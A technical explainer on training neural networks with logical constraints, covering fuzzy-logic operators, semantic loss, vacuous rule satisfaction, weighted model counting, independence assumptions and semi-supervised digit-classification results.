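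One of Fischer and colleagues' constraints applies to a classifier with 100 classes, including "baby", "boy" and "woman" but not "person". It requires the combined probability p of all the human classes to be either very small or very large. If the limits are 0.05 and 0.95, the loss between them is (p − 0.05)(0.95 − p), which is 0.16 at p = 0.7. The slope there is −0.4, so training raises p. At p = 0.3 the slope is +0.4, so training lowers p. The loss therefore pushes p towards the nearer limit, whether or not that gives the correct answer.

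Fischer and colleagues prove that DL2's loss is zero exactly when the constraint holds, and show why they avoided Łukasiewicz's functions. If the constraint is that two numbers both equal 1, and both are now 0.2, Łukasiewicz's "and" gives 0 and still gives 0 after a small rise in either number, so gradient descent has no direction to follow. DL2's loss is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, and gradient descent lowers it by raising both numbers. DL2 can also search near the training examples for inputs that break the constraint, and train the network on those.

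The proof applies only when the loss is exactly zero, which training rarely achieves. Above zero, the size of the loss can be misleading because it can depend on how a rule is written. "At most 10" and "at most 10 or at most 8" are the same requirement, but DL2 gives the number 13 a loss of 3 under the first and 3 × 5 = 15 under the second.

### What the slopes reveal

The chair example uses moderate numbers, and the functions behave worse on some other inputs. Łukasiewicz's "and" has zero slope whenever a + b is below 1, which is half of all possible inputs and includes the cases where the statement is most clearly false. A threshold implication has zero slope whenever a ≤ c. If the network gives "raven" 0.499 and "black" 0.5, the rule counts as fully true and the network learns nothing from it, even though both predictions are uncertain.

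Gödel's functions nearly always have a slope, but for only one input at a time. Any formula built from them has the same limitation, so the computer evaluates every statement in a long rule to correct just one. Training can also get stuck, as it does on "(A or B) and (not A, or C)" when A starts at 0.4, B at 0.2 and C at 0.1. Training raises A until it passes 0.5. The second half of the formula is then less true than the first, so training lowers A again. Raising B or C would solve the problem, but neither ever has a slope. Van Krieken and colleagues found a full solution to this formula from only 88.8% of random starting points.

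The product "and" corrects both inputs, but only weakly when both are close to false, which is when correction is needed most. The slope for A is b, so if A and B both have a truth value of 0.1, each gets a slope of only 0.1. The product "or" makes more sense because the slope for A is 1 − b, which is large when B is unlikely to make the statement true by itself.

All three families depend somewhat on how a person writes the rule. For example, "it is a car and it is not moving" is equivalent to the clumsier "it is a car, and it is not both a car and moving". With "car" at 0.9 and "moving" at 0.8, the product functions give the short version a truth value of 0.18 and the long one 0.252. The slope for "car" is 0.2 in the short version but −0.44 in the long one, so training on the long version lowers "car", although the statement can't be true unless the object is a car. This error occurs because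 the long formula mentions "car" twice and the product treats the two mentions as independent. Semantic loss, which uses the probability that the whole formula holds, gives equivalent formulas the same value.

### The raven problem

Most background knowledge takes the form "for all x, if A then C", as in "if x is a raven, then x is black". *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) lists four possible explanations when a network predicts a raven that isn't black. The object may be a black raven, so the score for "black" should rise. It may not be a raven, so the score for "raven" should fall. The network may be wrong about both. Or the object may be a genuine exception, and neither score should change.

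The rule alone can't distinguish these cases, but lowering "raven" is usually the right correction because non-black things that aren't ravens far outnumber ravens. The product implication applies both corrections at once. Starting from 0.6 for "raven" and 0.5 for "black", gradient descent can end with "black" at 1 and "raven" at about 0.3. The increase in "black" was based on the object probably being a raven, but the final "raven" score means it probably isn't one.

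The raven paradox, which Carl Hempel discussed in 1945, is a related puzzle in philosophy. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven". If seeing an example of a statement supports it, then a white shoe, which is neither black nor a raven, supports the claim that all ravens are black. Something similar happens in training, because a white shoe satisfies the rule as well as a black raven does. A network that has identified a thousand black ravens and one red one gets the same truth value for the rule as a network that has identified a thousand white shoes and one red raven.

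The slopes make this a practical problem. Suppose a batch contains a thousand ordinary objects, each of which the network scores at 0.05 for both "raven" and "black", and one object that it scores at 0.9 for "raven" and 0.2 for "black". With the product implication and the sum of logarithms, each ordinary object has a slope of about −1 on "raven", for a total of about −1,000. The one object that seriously breaks the rule has a slope of −2.9 on "raven" and 3.2 on "black". The sigmoid that produces the outputs shrinks the push from each ordinary object about twentyfold before it reaches the network's parameters, but together these pushes still far outweigh the one from the object that breaks the rule. Most of the training signal therefore lowers the "raven" score of objects that the network already rates as unlikely to be ravens.

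### Sigmoidal implications

Van Krieken and colleagues propose to reduce the slope where the rule is already nearly true. They take an existing implication I, pass its value through a sigmoid curve, and rescale the result so that it still runs from 0 to 1. With the curve centred on one half, the new truth value is

[(1 + e^(s/2)) · σ(s(I − ½)) − 1] / (e^(s/2) − 1)

where σ is the sigmoid function and s sets how steep the curve is. At s = 9, the value they favoured, this multiplies the slopes of the original implication by about 2.3 where its truth is 0.5 and by only 0.1 where its truth is 1.

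In the batch above, each ordinary object's slope on "raven" shrinks from about −1 to −0.14. For the object that breaks the rule, the slopes grow to −7.0 on "raven" and 7.8 on "black". The thousand ordinary objects still have the larger total, but by a much smaller margin. The sigmoid doesn't change the relative strength of the two corrections for any one object, so it doesn't help determine which is right.

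### Testing the functions on handwritten digits

Van Krieken and colleagues tested which of these properties matter in practice by training a small network to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. They kept the labels for only 1% of the images, or roughly 600. Trained on the labelled images alone, the network reached 95.2% accuracy on the test images.

For the other 99%, the researchers wrote rules about pairs of images and gave the network an extra output for "same", meaning that two images show the same digit. Under one rule, if both images are zeros, they are the same. Under another, if one is a zero and the two are the same, the other is also a zero. The researchers repeated these rules for all ten digits and added that if the first image is the same as the second, the second is the same as the first. The network learned "same" from pairs of labelled images as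 well as from the rules.

When all the functions came from one family, only product clearly helped. It reached 96.5%, compared with 95.3% for Gödel and 94.9% for Łukasiewicz. The researchers then held everything else fixed, with the sum of logarithms for "for all", and varied only the implication:

| Implication | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Product, rewritten | 96.3% |
| Product, rewritten, with sigmoid | 96.3% |
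| Łukasiewicz | 96.0% |
| Gödel, rewritten | 95.7% |
| Product, threshold | 93.6% |
| Gödel, threshold | 90.5% |

The last two did worse than no rules at all. Łukasiewicz and Gödel's threshold form raise the consequent by the same amount under the same conditions, but only Łukasiewicz also lowers the antecedent. Łukasiewicz scored 5.5 points higher, so the slopes on the antecedent can't simply be left out, even though they produce the raven problem.

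The all-product version supports this too. About 92% of its total slope was on antecedents, and 99% of that went in the right direction. That 99% is easy to reach, because two random images are both zeros in only about one pair in a hundred, so denying that they are is almost always correct. The other 8% of the slope was on consequents, and 72% of that was correct, far above the roughly 10% expected from guessing.

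The sigmoid made no difference in the table, but with a plainer version of gradient descent it reached 97.3%, against 96.9% for the ordinary product implication. Rules also worked better in combination. In a further test with the sigmoid, the rules that infer "same" from the digits gave 95.6% alone, those that infer a digit from "same" gave 95.2%, and both sets together gave 97.1%.

The paper's best result, 98.0%, came from combining these rules with a second set, about pairs of digits that add up to 9, and mixing functions from different families. "For all" used the product version with logarithms, "if-then" used the product version with the sigmoid, and "and" and "or" used a family named after Ronald Yager, with a setting that puts them between Łukasiewicz and Gödel. Such a mixture breaks the usual laws of logic. For example, when A and C are both 0.5, "if A then C" has a truth value of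 0.91, while "not A, or C", which should mean the same, has 0.79. Anyone using the best-performing system therefore has to phrase each rule carefully.

It is also hard to predict which mixtures will work. When the researchers put the product "and" and "or" into their mixed set for the sums-to-9 task, accuracy fell to 20.3%, though the all-product set had reached 96.1%. They could not have predicted this from the slopes of each function alone.

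Accuracy without rules varied by about 0.2 points, so differences of that size between functions mean little. The 98.0% figure is the best of dozens of configurations that the researchers compared on the test images. Still, the rules removed more than half of the errors, though they lengthened training from 35 minutes to 1 hour 52 minutes. Van Krieken and colleagues acknowledge that Ladder Networks, a semi-supervised method from 2015, had already reached 98.9% with only 100 labels and no logical rules.

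The product functions were also the safest choice in a newer experiment. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) trained networks to read pairs of digits using only their sums as labels. The product functions reached 91.7% accuracy on the digits, Łukasiewicz 87.5% and Gödel 82.9%.

### Satisfying a rule by denying its antecedent

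Lowering an antecedent's truth value is usually correct, but a network can overdo it. A network that classifies nothing as a raven satisfies "all ravens are black" perfectly but learns nothing about ravens, a problem called vacuous satisfaction. *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) includes an experiment that makes this easy to see.

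They trained a network on MNIST with labels for every digit except 6. In place of the missing labels, they supplied the rule "if the image rotated by 180 degrees is a 9, then the original is a 6". The network could learn 9 from labelled examples, so in principle it could use the rule to work out what a 6 looks like.

About a tenth of the test images are sixes, so a network that never answers "6" can't score much above 90%. Without the rule, the network scored 89.4% and never recognised a 6. With DL2, it scored 89.3% and still never recognised one, although it satisfied the rule on 91.3% of the sixes, up from 27.4%. It had learned not to label upside-down sixes as nines. With semantic loss, the network satisfied the rule on 97.0% of the sixes and again recognised none of them.

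The slopes of the penalty explain why training favours this solution. Let p be the probability that the rotated image is a 9, and q the probability that the original is a 6. In its simplest form, the penalty is p(1 − q). None of the labelled examples is a 6, so the network has learned to rule out that answer and q starts near zero. Suppose p is 0.7 and q is 0.01. The slopes on p and q are then 0.99 and −0.7, which are similar in size. But training adjusts the network's raw scores, and the softmax that turns scores into probabilities makes a probability near zero respond very little to changes in its score. With the softmax included, the slopes are about 0.21 for the score of "9" and −0.007 for the score of "6", so training lowers the first about thirty times faster than it raises the second. An actual label of "6" would avoid this problem because its loss, −log q, has a slope of −1/q, which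 grows in size as q shrinks and cancels the softmax's weak response.

Li and colleagues' solution has two parts. They first give each alternative in an "or" its own adjustable weight, which they call a dual variable. For this rule the cost becomes

τ × (cost of "the rotated image is not a 9") + (1 − τ) × (cost of "the original is a 6")

with τ between 0 and 1. Training adjusts τ to make this cost as small as possible, while for an "and" it adjusts the weights to make the cost as large as possible. The weights are meant to record how each example satisfies the rule. Once they have settled, the cost equals the smallest cost in an "or" and the largest in an "and", much as with Gödel's functions, but training reaches that point gradually and can correct several statements on the way. Li and colleagues also prove that a stricter formula never has a lower cost than a looser one, which rules out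 DL2's confusion over "at most 10 or at most 8".

They also replace the fixed weight λ on the constraint loss. They divide this loss by a running estimate of its typical size, so the rule gets more weight as violations become smaller.

With both changes, the network reached 98.8% accuracy over all ten digits, about the same as with a full set of labels. It recognised 97.7% of the sixes. On USPS, another collection of handwritten digits, it scored 80.2%, compared with 75.4% without the rule and 82.1% for a network trained with every label.

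In another of their tests, a network predicted the shortest distance between points in a graph, subject to rules like "the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A". DL2 raised the share of satisfied constraints from 43.9% to 65.3%, but the average error also rose, from 2.07 to 2.68, so satisfying the rules more often doesn't guarantee better predictions. Their own method satisfied 69.0% of the constraints and lowered the error to 1.87.

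The dual variables may not explain the digit result. A weight chosen to minimise the loss of an "or" should favour whichever alternative already has the lower loss, and at the start of training that is the one saying the digit is not a 9.

### A second attempt at the unlabelled 6

In July 2026 Takemura and Inoue repeated the experiment in their own setup, with 10,000 training examples and averages over ten runs, and got a different result for Li and colleagues' method:

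| Method | Accuracy on all digits | Rotated 6 not called a 9 | 6 recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 88.4% | 33.0% | 0.0% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 60.5% | 99.6% | 7.8% |
| Semantic loss | 76.1% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 83.5% | 96.9% | 0.0% |
| Takemura and Inoue's method | 96.7% | 77.7% | 92.3% |
| DeepStochLog | 97.0% | 35.0% | 97.7% |

This suggests that the remedy is fragile, but it doesn't show that Li and colleagues' original result was wrong. Takemura and Inoue trained every method for only five passes through the data, and a method with extra weights to adjust may need longer training or different settings.

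Takemura and Inoue's own method builds on one from their earlier paper, *Differentiable Logic Programming for Distant Supervision* (2024). It stores a set of rules as a table of zeros and ones, with a row for each rule and a column for each statement and each negation. Multiplying this table by the network's outputs and capping the results at 1 gives the degree to which each rule's conditions hold. For a constraint, the method adds an artificial statement, z, that is true when the constraint is broken. Here, z is true if the rotated image is a 9 and the original is not a 6. The target for z is always false, and ordinary cross-entropy penalises any departure from that target.

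They attribute their success to the direct link between each network output and one statement in the rules, which they say forces the network to give definite answers instead of satisfying a rule with partial truth values. That explanation is incomplete, because a network can give a definite no for the 9 and still satisfy the rule vacuously. Their calculation also amounts to Łukasiewicz's "and", so it is itself a kind of fuzzy logic. In their tests, NeurASP, which also links outputs directly to statements, never recognised a 6, while DeepStochLog, which is based on probabilistic grammars, did better than their method without such a table. They conclude that both the link and the way a system optimises contribute.

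The method also did less well on the reversed task, in which 9 was the digit without labels, recognising 65.6% of the nines compared with 96.2% for DeepStochLog. In both versions, every unlabelled training image showed the missing digit, a hint the network would not get from a real collection of unlabelled images. If all ten digits were mixed together, the rule's antecedent would be false for most of the images, and the network could satisfy the rule even more easily by denying the antecedent.

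## How is a loss computed from the probability that a rule holds?

Fuzzy logic treats a network's outputs as degrees of truth, whereas semantic loss treats them as probabilities. Imagine one biased coin for each statement, which lands on "true" with the probability that the network gives. Tossing every coin once produces a world, and that world either satisfies the rule or doesn't. The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that it does:

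semantic loss = −log Σ (worlds x that satisfy the rule) [ Π (i true in x) pᵢ × Π (i false in x) (1 − pᵢ) ]

Each product is the probability of one world, and the sum includes only the worlds that the rule allows. The penalty for the moving traffic light was this loss for a rule with two statements.

If a formula mentions each statement only once, the product functions of fuzzy logic compute the same probability. The chair rule is such a formula, so its semantic loss is −log 0.615, or about 0.49, and training lowers the two confident predictions as before. Semantic loss therefore doesn't solve the raven problem. Its advantage is in formulas that repeat statements, such as the longer version of "it is a car and it is not moving".

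### Why this function

Xu and colleagues derive the loss from a list of requirements. The main ones are:

- A formula that is always true has a loss of zero.
- A stricter formula never has a lower loss than a looser one.
- The loss for a single statement is proportional to the cross-entropy for the matching label.
- The losses of two formulas about separate statements add up.
- If two formulas can't both be true, then for some positive constant K, K^(−loss) for "one or the other" is the sum of K^(−loss) for each.

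A world makes every statement either true or false, so its loss is a sum of cross-entropies, and K^(−loss) is a product of probabilities. A rule is true in several worlds that exclude one another, so K^(−loss) for the rule is the sum of those products. Xu and colleagues prove that only this loss and its multiples meet all their requirements.

The proof's last requirement is that K^(−loss) must add up as probabilities do, and the one before it is that separate statements are treated as independent. Someone who rejects either requirement can reasonably choose another loss.

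The second requirement explains why wording doesn't matter. If two formulas are equivalent, each is at least as strict as the other, so their losses must be equal. Fuzzy translations can give equivalent formulas different losses. For example, "exactly one of three" can be written as a list of the three allowed cases, or as "at least one, and no two together". With outputs of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, Łukasiewicz's functions give the first version a truth value of 0.2 and the second a truth value of 1, so the second leaves nothing to correct in training.

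Xu and colleagues tried two fuzzy versions of this rule on handwritten digits and got no useful signal from either. But the paper's appendix prints one of them as "exactly two of three", so it isn't clear what they ran.

### Exactly one of three classes

Here is the semantic loss of "exactly one class is true" for two sets of outputs:

| | Outputs 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | Outputs 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
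| Only the first class | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.378 | 0.812 |
| Only the second class | 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.108 | 0.005 |
| Only the third class | 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.028 | 0.005 |
| Probability that the rule holds | 0.514 | 0.822 |
| Semantic loss | 0.67 | 0.20 |

For the first set of outputs, the slopes of the semantic loss are −0.56, 0.43 and 0.51, so training raises the leading class and lowers the other two, whatever the picture shows. The loss therefore rewards decisive predictions whether or not they are correct. If the correct answer is the third class, the outputs 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 are a worse prediction than the first set, and cross-entropy rises from 2.30 to 3.00, but the semantic loss falls from 0.67 to 0.20.

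Both sets of outputs could come from a softmax. Softmax outputs are usually read as the probabilities of a single choice among classes, and under that reading the rule is certain to hold and the loss is zero. The loss is positive here only because it treats the three outputs as probabilities of independent yes-or-no events.

Training the network to be decisive can still improve its accuracy on unlabelled data. If the boundary between two classes runs through a dense cluster of images, the network gives many of them similar probabilities for both classes, and training can lower the loss by moving the boundary into a gap between clusters. The labelled images then determine which class each cluster gets. But if the network starts by assigning most of a cluster to the wrong class, lowering the loss reinforces the mistake. Xu and colleagues gave this loss term a weight of only 0.005 in their image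 experiments.

### Turning a formula into a circuit

Adding up the probabilities of all the worlds that satisfy a formula is called weighted model counting. For "exactly one of n classes", there are n allowed worlds and each requires n multiplications, so a thousand classes need about a million. A running tally is much faster. It goes through the classes in turn and stores two numbers, the probability that no class has been true so far and the probability that exactly one has:

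| After | None so far | Exactly one so far |
|---|---|---|
| First class (0.6) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Second class (0.3) | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54 |
| Third class (0.1) | 0.28 × 0.9 = 0.252 | 0.54 × 0.9 + 0.28 × 0.1 = 0.514 |

The answer is the same, but the work now grows in proportion to n.

This tally is a small arithmetic circuit, a network of additions and multiplications that reuses its intermediate results. A compiler can produce such circuits by rewriting the formula as a logical circuit of "and" and "or" gates, then replacing every "and" with multiplication and every "or" with addition.

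The replacement doesn't work on every formula. Applied directly to "at least one, and no two together", it gives 1.0 × 1.1 × 1.3 × 1.6 = 2.29, which can't be a probability. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction*, explain the two properties that the compiler has to establish. The inputs of each "and" must share no statements, so that multiplying their probabilities is correct. The inputs of each "or" must never be true together, so that addition doesn't count any world twice. For example, they split the rule "if A and B, then C" into three mutually exclusive cases: A is false, or A is true and B is false, or all three are true.

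A second pass through the circuit, from the result back to the inputs, gives the slope for every network output. In the tally, the third class's probability multiplies 0.28 and its complement multiplies 0.54, so the slope of the final probability is 0.28 − 0.54 = −0.26. Dividing by −0.514 gives the loss slope of 0.51. Gradient descent then carries these slopes back into the network as for any other loss. Both passes take time proportional to the size of the circuit.

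### When the calculation becomes too expensive

Weighted model counting is at least as hard as counting the worlds that satisfy a rule. If every output is 0.5, all 2ⁿ worlds are equally likely, so multiplying the rule's probability by 2ⁿ gives the number of worlds that satisfy it. Counting these worlds is #P-complete, which means that it is at least as hard as any problem of counting solutions that a program can check quickly. No known method is fast on every formula. Compiling the formula into a circuit has the same problem, because in the worst case the circuit grows exponentially with the formula.

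Many useful rules are much easier. "Exactly one" needs only the two running numbers. Compilation is also efficient when statements interact locally, so that the program has to track only a few at a time. Rules with few solutions are easy to compile too. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, a ranking of four kinds of sushi uses 16 statements, and only 24 of the 65,536 worlds are valid rankings. The program compiles the circuit for a fixed rule once and reuses it throughout training.

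Graphics processors work best on large, regular blocks of numbers, but arithmetic circuits are irregular and have few connections per gate. *KLay* (2024) introduces a way of storing circuits so that these processors can evaluate them efficiently using standard operations. This speeds up each training step, but the circuit still has to fit in memory.

Other methods avoid the full calculation. One is to toss the coins many times and count how often the rule holds, but this can fail early in training. If the label is the sum of two 15-digit numbers and the network's predictions are still random, fewer than one toss in 10¹⁵ will match it, so the samples contain nothing to learn from. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) describe several better approaches in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*. EXAL samples only worlds that explain the label and reweights them.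 A-NeSI trains another neural network to predict the result of the calculation. Anytime methods search through worlds and keep guaranteed bounds on the probability. For example, if the search has found allowed worlds with a total probability of 0.40 and forbidden worlds with a total of 0.35, the answer lies between 0.40 and 0.65, and the program can stop there or continue.

On the 15-digit sums, approximation reduces accuracy only slightly. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) lists results for networks that learn to read the 30 handwritten digits from the sum alone. The best exact method gets 79.0% of sums completely right, compared with 76.8% for A-NeSI and 73.3% for EXAL, which are both approximate. Scallop, another established system, ran out of time. Getting all 30 digits right 77% of the time requires about 99.1% accuracy on each digit, if errors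 are independent.

The approximations do worse on the harder problem of finding the route with the lowest total weight across a 30 × 30 map when the network has to infer the weight of each square. With five possible weights per square, there are 5⁹⁰⁰ combinations. EXAL found a lowest-weight route on 80.9% of maps and A-NeSI on 17.1%, although both reached about 94% on 12 × 12 maps.

Marra and colleagues argue that such difficulties don't justify a blanket claim that these methods cannot scale, since the computation required depends on the rule and on how much accuracy the task needs. They acknowledge that faster hardware doesn't remove the combinatorial explosion.

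### Independent outputs and uncertainty

Treating the outputs as separate coin tosses assumes that they are independent given the input. This keeps the calculation manageable, because the network supplies n probabilities instead of one for each of 2ⁿ worlds. It also limits which probability distributions over worlds the network can represent.

In a blurred photograph of a traffic light, one lamp is clearly lit, but nobody can tell whether it is the red or the green one. The sensible belief is a 50% chance of "only red" and a 50% chance of "only green". A network with independent outputs can set both lamps to 0.5, but it then gives a 25% chance to both being lit, which the rule forbids, and a 25% chance to neither. The rule holds with probability 0.75, so the semantic loss is −log 0.75, or 0.29. The loss reaches zero only if the network gives one of the lamps a probability of 0.

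Van Krieken and colleagues proved in 2024 that this happens with every rule. A network with independent outputs reaches zero loss only if it is completely certain about enough statements to guarantee that the rule holds. For "not both lamps", certainty about one lamp is enough. For "exactly one class", the network has to be certain about every class, which explains the decisiveness in the three-class example. This effect helps a network learn from clear but unlabelled pictures, but it also makes the network overconfident about ambiguous ones.

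In their 2024 chapter, Ahmed and colleagues add a second penalty, on uncertainty among the allowed worlds, to make the network more decisive. They assume that each input has features that identify one right answer. That is reasonable for a clear digit, but the blurred traffic light has no such features.

Independence can also make training harder. When two digits must add up to 3, a network can put all its probability on "0 and 3" or all of it on "1 and 2", and either way the loss is zero. Halfway between them, each digit has a 50% chance of either value, so the sum is right only half the time and the loss is 0.69. Van Krieken and colleagues show that the solutions to digit addition are all isolated points like these, so if a network settles on the wrong pair, its loss has to rise before it can reach the right one. If the network could represent any distribution over worlds, it could shift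 probability from one pair to the other without increasing the loss.

### The dispute over independence

Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires attribute the bias to missing negative examples. When the training data for their toy traffic light, made of handwritten digits, included pairs that broke the rule, two independent networks learned to recognise the digits almost perfectly. Without those pairs, the networks always predicted that both lamps were off. A single network with a softmax over the four worlds did badly even with negative examples, because whichever allowed world started with slightly more probability ended up with most of it.

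They say that van Krieken and colleagues used a "truncated" form of the original semantic loss. But Xu and colleagues also defined the loss with only one term, for a formula that must hold, so the 2024 analysis applies to their definition. A rule that is always true also has no negative examples, since no real street scene can break it. The reply is stronger for indirect supervision, where the label varies from one example to the next. It also correctly points out that semi-supervised training uses the constraint loss alongside ordinary labels, which can settle what the rule leaves open.

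In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) answered with a task that includes both kinds of label but remains ambiguous. Each example shows two handwritten digits, each either 0 or 1, and the label records whether they differ. Swapping the meanings of 0 and 1 leaves every label correct, so the data give no evidence for which reading is right. All 20 independent networks learned to predict the labels, but 11 had confidently swapped the digits. An independent network that expressed its uncertainty by giving each digit a 50% chance of being 1 would no longer predict the labels.

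They also tested networks that could represent dependence, with two losses. One was semantic loss. The other, an "even-split" loss, trains the network to divide its probability equally among all the worlds that fit the label. Calibration error is the average gap between how confident a network is and how often it is right, so lower is better:

| Network and loss | Digits correct, toy traffic light | Calibration error, toy traffic light | Calibration error, ambiguous task |
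|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, semantic loss | 99.9% | 0.2 | 55.0 |
| Four-way softmax, semantic loss | 69.3% | 29.7 | 45.0 |
| Four-way softmax, even-split loss | 75.7% | 0.8 | 6.6 |
| One digit after the other, semantic loss | 99.9% | 0.1 | 55.0 |
| One digit after the other, even-split loss | 88.8% | 15.0 | 10.2 |

Van Krieken and colleagues cite the network that predicts one digit and then the other as evidence that a good design can handle both tasks, but it needed a different loss for each. With semantic loss, it was as overconfident on the ambiguous task as the independent network was, and with the even-split loss, it classified fewer digits correctly on the task with a definite answer. Someone choosing a loss would therefore need to know in advance whether the labels determine the concepts.

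Marra and colleagues call independence a modelling choice, not a requirement of the field. DeepProbLog, a language that combines neural networks with probabilistic logic programs, can represent the blurred traffic light by adding a coin that decides which lamp is lit. Both lamps then depend on the coin, which is itself independent of everything else. Van Krieken and colleagues accept this, but reply that standard benchmarks come with fixed programs and that researchers don't add such coins in practice. Assuming independence does little harm when the data determine each concept, and it even helped on the toy traffic light, but it is a limitation when the input or the labels leave several answers open.

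### Building the rule into the output layer

One way to allow dependence is to remove the forbidden worlds and rescale the rest. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, replace the network's last layer with one that computes

p(y | x) = q(y | x) × c(x, y) / Z(x)

where q is the network's own distribution over worlds, c is 1 if the world satisfies the rule and 0 otherwise, and Z is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With the outputs 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the rule "exactly one", Z is 0.514. The three allowed worlds get 0.74, 0.21 and 0.05, and every other world gets zero, so the prediction can't break the rule.

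The layer can also use a weighted mixture of several independent distributions for q. Two are enough for the blurred traffic light, one with only the red lamp lit and the other with only the green. If the circuits for q and c split their statements in compatible ways, the calculation is exact and takes time proportional to the product of the circuits' sizes. This can still take a long time, since Ahmed and colleagues report a circuit of size 10¹⁰ for routes across a 12 × 12 map. Van Krieken and colleagues showed in 2024 that representing uncertainty over any set of worlds can require exponentially many mixture components.

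Ahmed and colleagues compared the layer with penalties on two route-finding tasks, a 4 × 4 grid and 12 × 12 maps from the computer game Warcraft II:

| Method | Grid: exactly right | Grid: valid route | Warcraft: exactly right | Warcraft: valid route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 5.6% | 7.0% | 55.0% | 56.9% |
| Semantic loss | 28.5% | 75.2% | 59.4% | 61.2% |
| Semantic loss and penalty on uncertainty | 30.1% | 91.6% | not tested | not tested |
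| Semantic probabilistic layer | 37.6% | 100% | 78.2% | 100% |

The layer did best on both, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of enforcing the rule from the effect of the richer distribution. On the Warcraft maps, it got slightly fewer individual squares right (96.3% against 97.7%) because when it is wrong, it produces a different complete route.

All of these networks were trained on labelled examples. A layer that guarantees the rule is satisfied has a semantic loss of zero on every input, so the rule provides no learning signal on unlabelled inputs.

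### Revealing the concepts step by step

Neurosymbolic diffusion does not need one large circuit. The network starts with every concept hidden and reveals them gradually, basing each prediction on the values already revealed. For the blurred traffic light, it might first reveal the red lamp, as lit or unlit with equal probability. If the red lamp is lit, the network then predicts that the green one is off. Each step treats the remaining concepts as independent, but the finished worlds still have the right dependence between concepts. Revealing both lamps in the same step would repeat the error of treating them as independent.

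Only the final answer has a label, so training begins by sampling concept values that fit it exactly or nearly. The first term of the loss trains the network to restore some of these values after they are hidden. A second term rewards concepts that lead to the right answer, and a third discourages the network from settling on one explanation too early. The second term again requires weighted model counting, which van Krieken and colleagues approximate by sampling. They score each part of the answer separately, so a sample that gets half of a route right still provides some training signal.

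On the 30 × 30 maps, this method found an optimal route 97.4% of the time, far more often than EXAL or A-NeSI. It isn't clear how much of that gain comes from representing dependence, since those methods also search for good samples differently. On the 15-digit sums, where the labels leave no lasting ambiguity, it scored 77.3%, about the same as A-NeSI.

The diffusion method's benefits for uncertainty are clearer. On a digit task designed so that the labels don't determine every digit, two methods with independent outputs had calibration errors of about 70. The diffusion method's error was 38, or 4.6 in a version that uses a compiled circuit. On real driving images, its calibration error was 19, compared with 39 for DeepProbLog, although DeepProbLog predicted the car's permitted actions slightly better.

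The method still needs either a manageable circuit or an answer that divides into parts. A route has hundreds of squares that can be scored separately, but a yes-or-no label can only be scored as a whole. If the network rarely guesses that label correctly, its samples again contain almost no signal.

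## How much do rules add when few examples are labelled?

Constraint losses can use unlabelled examples, so they should help most when labels are scarce. The best-known test comes from the paper that introduced semantic loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a rule holds. Xu and colleagues trained image classifiers with the rule that each image belongs to exactly one class, which contains no information about what any class looks like.

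For their main experiment they kept the labels of 100 MNIST digits, ten of each kind, and used roughly 50,000 other images without labels. The network received the pixels as an unordered list. This is a standard version of the test, which excludes methods that rely on the layout of an image, such as convolution or training on rotated copies. The researchers added random noise to every pixel and ran each of their own methods ten times:

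| Method | 100 labels | 1,000 labels | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 78.46% | 94.26% | 99.34% |
| Self-training | 72.55% | 87.43% | not tested |
| Entropy regularisation | 96.27% | 98.32% | 99.37% |
| Semantic loss | 98.38% | 98.78% | 99.36% |
| Ladder network | 98.94% | 99.16% | 99.43% |

With 100 labels, semantic loss raised accuracy by 20 points and came within 0.6 points of the ladder network, a method without logic that adds noise inside the network and trains it to remove that noise. Self-training, which uses the network's own predictions as labels, did worse than ignoring the unlabelled images. Every 1,000 steps, it added to the labelled set each unlabelled image for which the network gave one class a probability above 95%. It probably did worse because early mistakes became permanent labels.

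The figure of 100 labels is a little misleading, because the researchers used another 10,000 labelled images to choose the weight on the semantic loss, which someone with only 100 labels couldn't do. However, the same weight was best or nearly best in all their image experiments, so choosing it may not have needed so many labels.

### Entropy regularisation

Entropy measures how widely a set of probabilities is spread:

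entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

In 2005 Grandvalet and Bengio proposed a way to learn from unlabelled examples without writing any rules. They added the entropy of the model's predictions on those examples to the loss. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has the same amount, so training to reduce it makes the predictions more decisive.

The entropy is 0.90 for the outputs 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and 0.39 for the outputs 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The semantic loss of "exactly one class" is also lower for the second set of outputs, and the two penalties can improve accuracy for the same reason.

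On MNIST with 100 labels, entropy regularisation raised accuracy by 17.8 percentage points, about nine tenths of the 19.9 points gained with semantic loss. With 1,000 labels the gains were 4.1 and 4.5 points, again about nine tenths. The extra gain from semantic loss is still worth having, because with 100 labels it cut the error rate from 3.7% to 1.6%, well outside the variation between runs.

It is hard to credit even that remainder to logic, though. If there are two classes and the outputs come from a softmax, with probabilities p and 1 − p, the semantic loss of "exactly one" is

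−log(p² + (1 − p)²)

which is another standard measure of entropy, named after the mathematician Alfréd Rényi. The formula is less tidy for ten classes, but its effect is similar. The MNIST experiment therefore mostly compares two penalties on indecision, one of which can be derived from logic.

### Clothes, photographs and a second attempt

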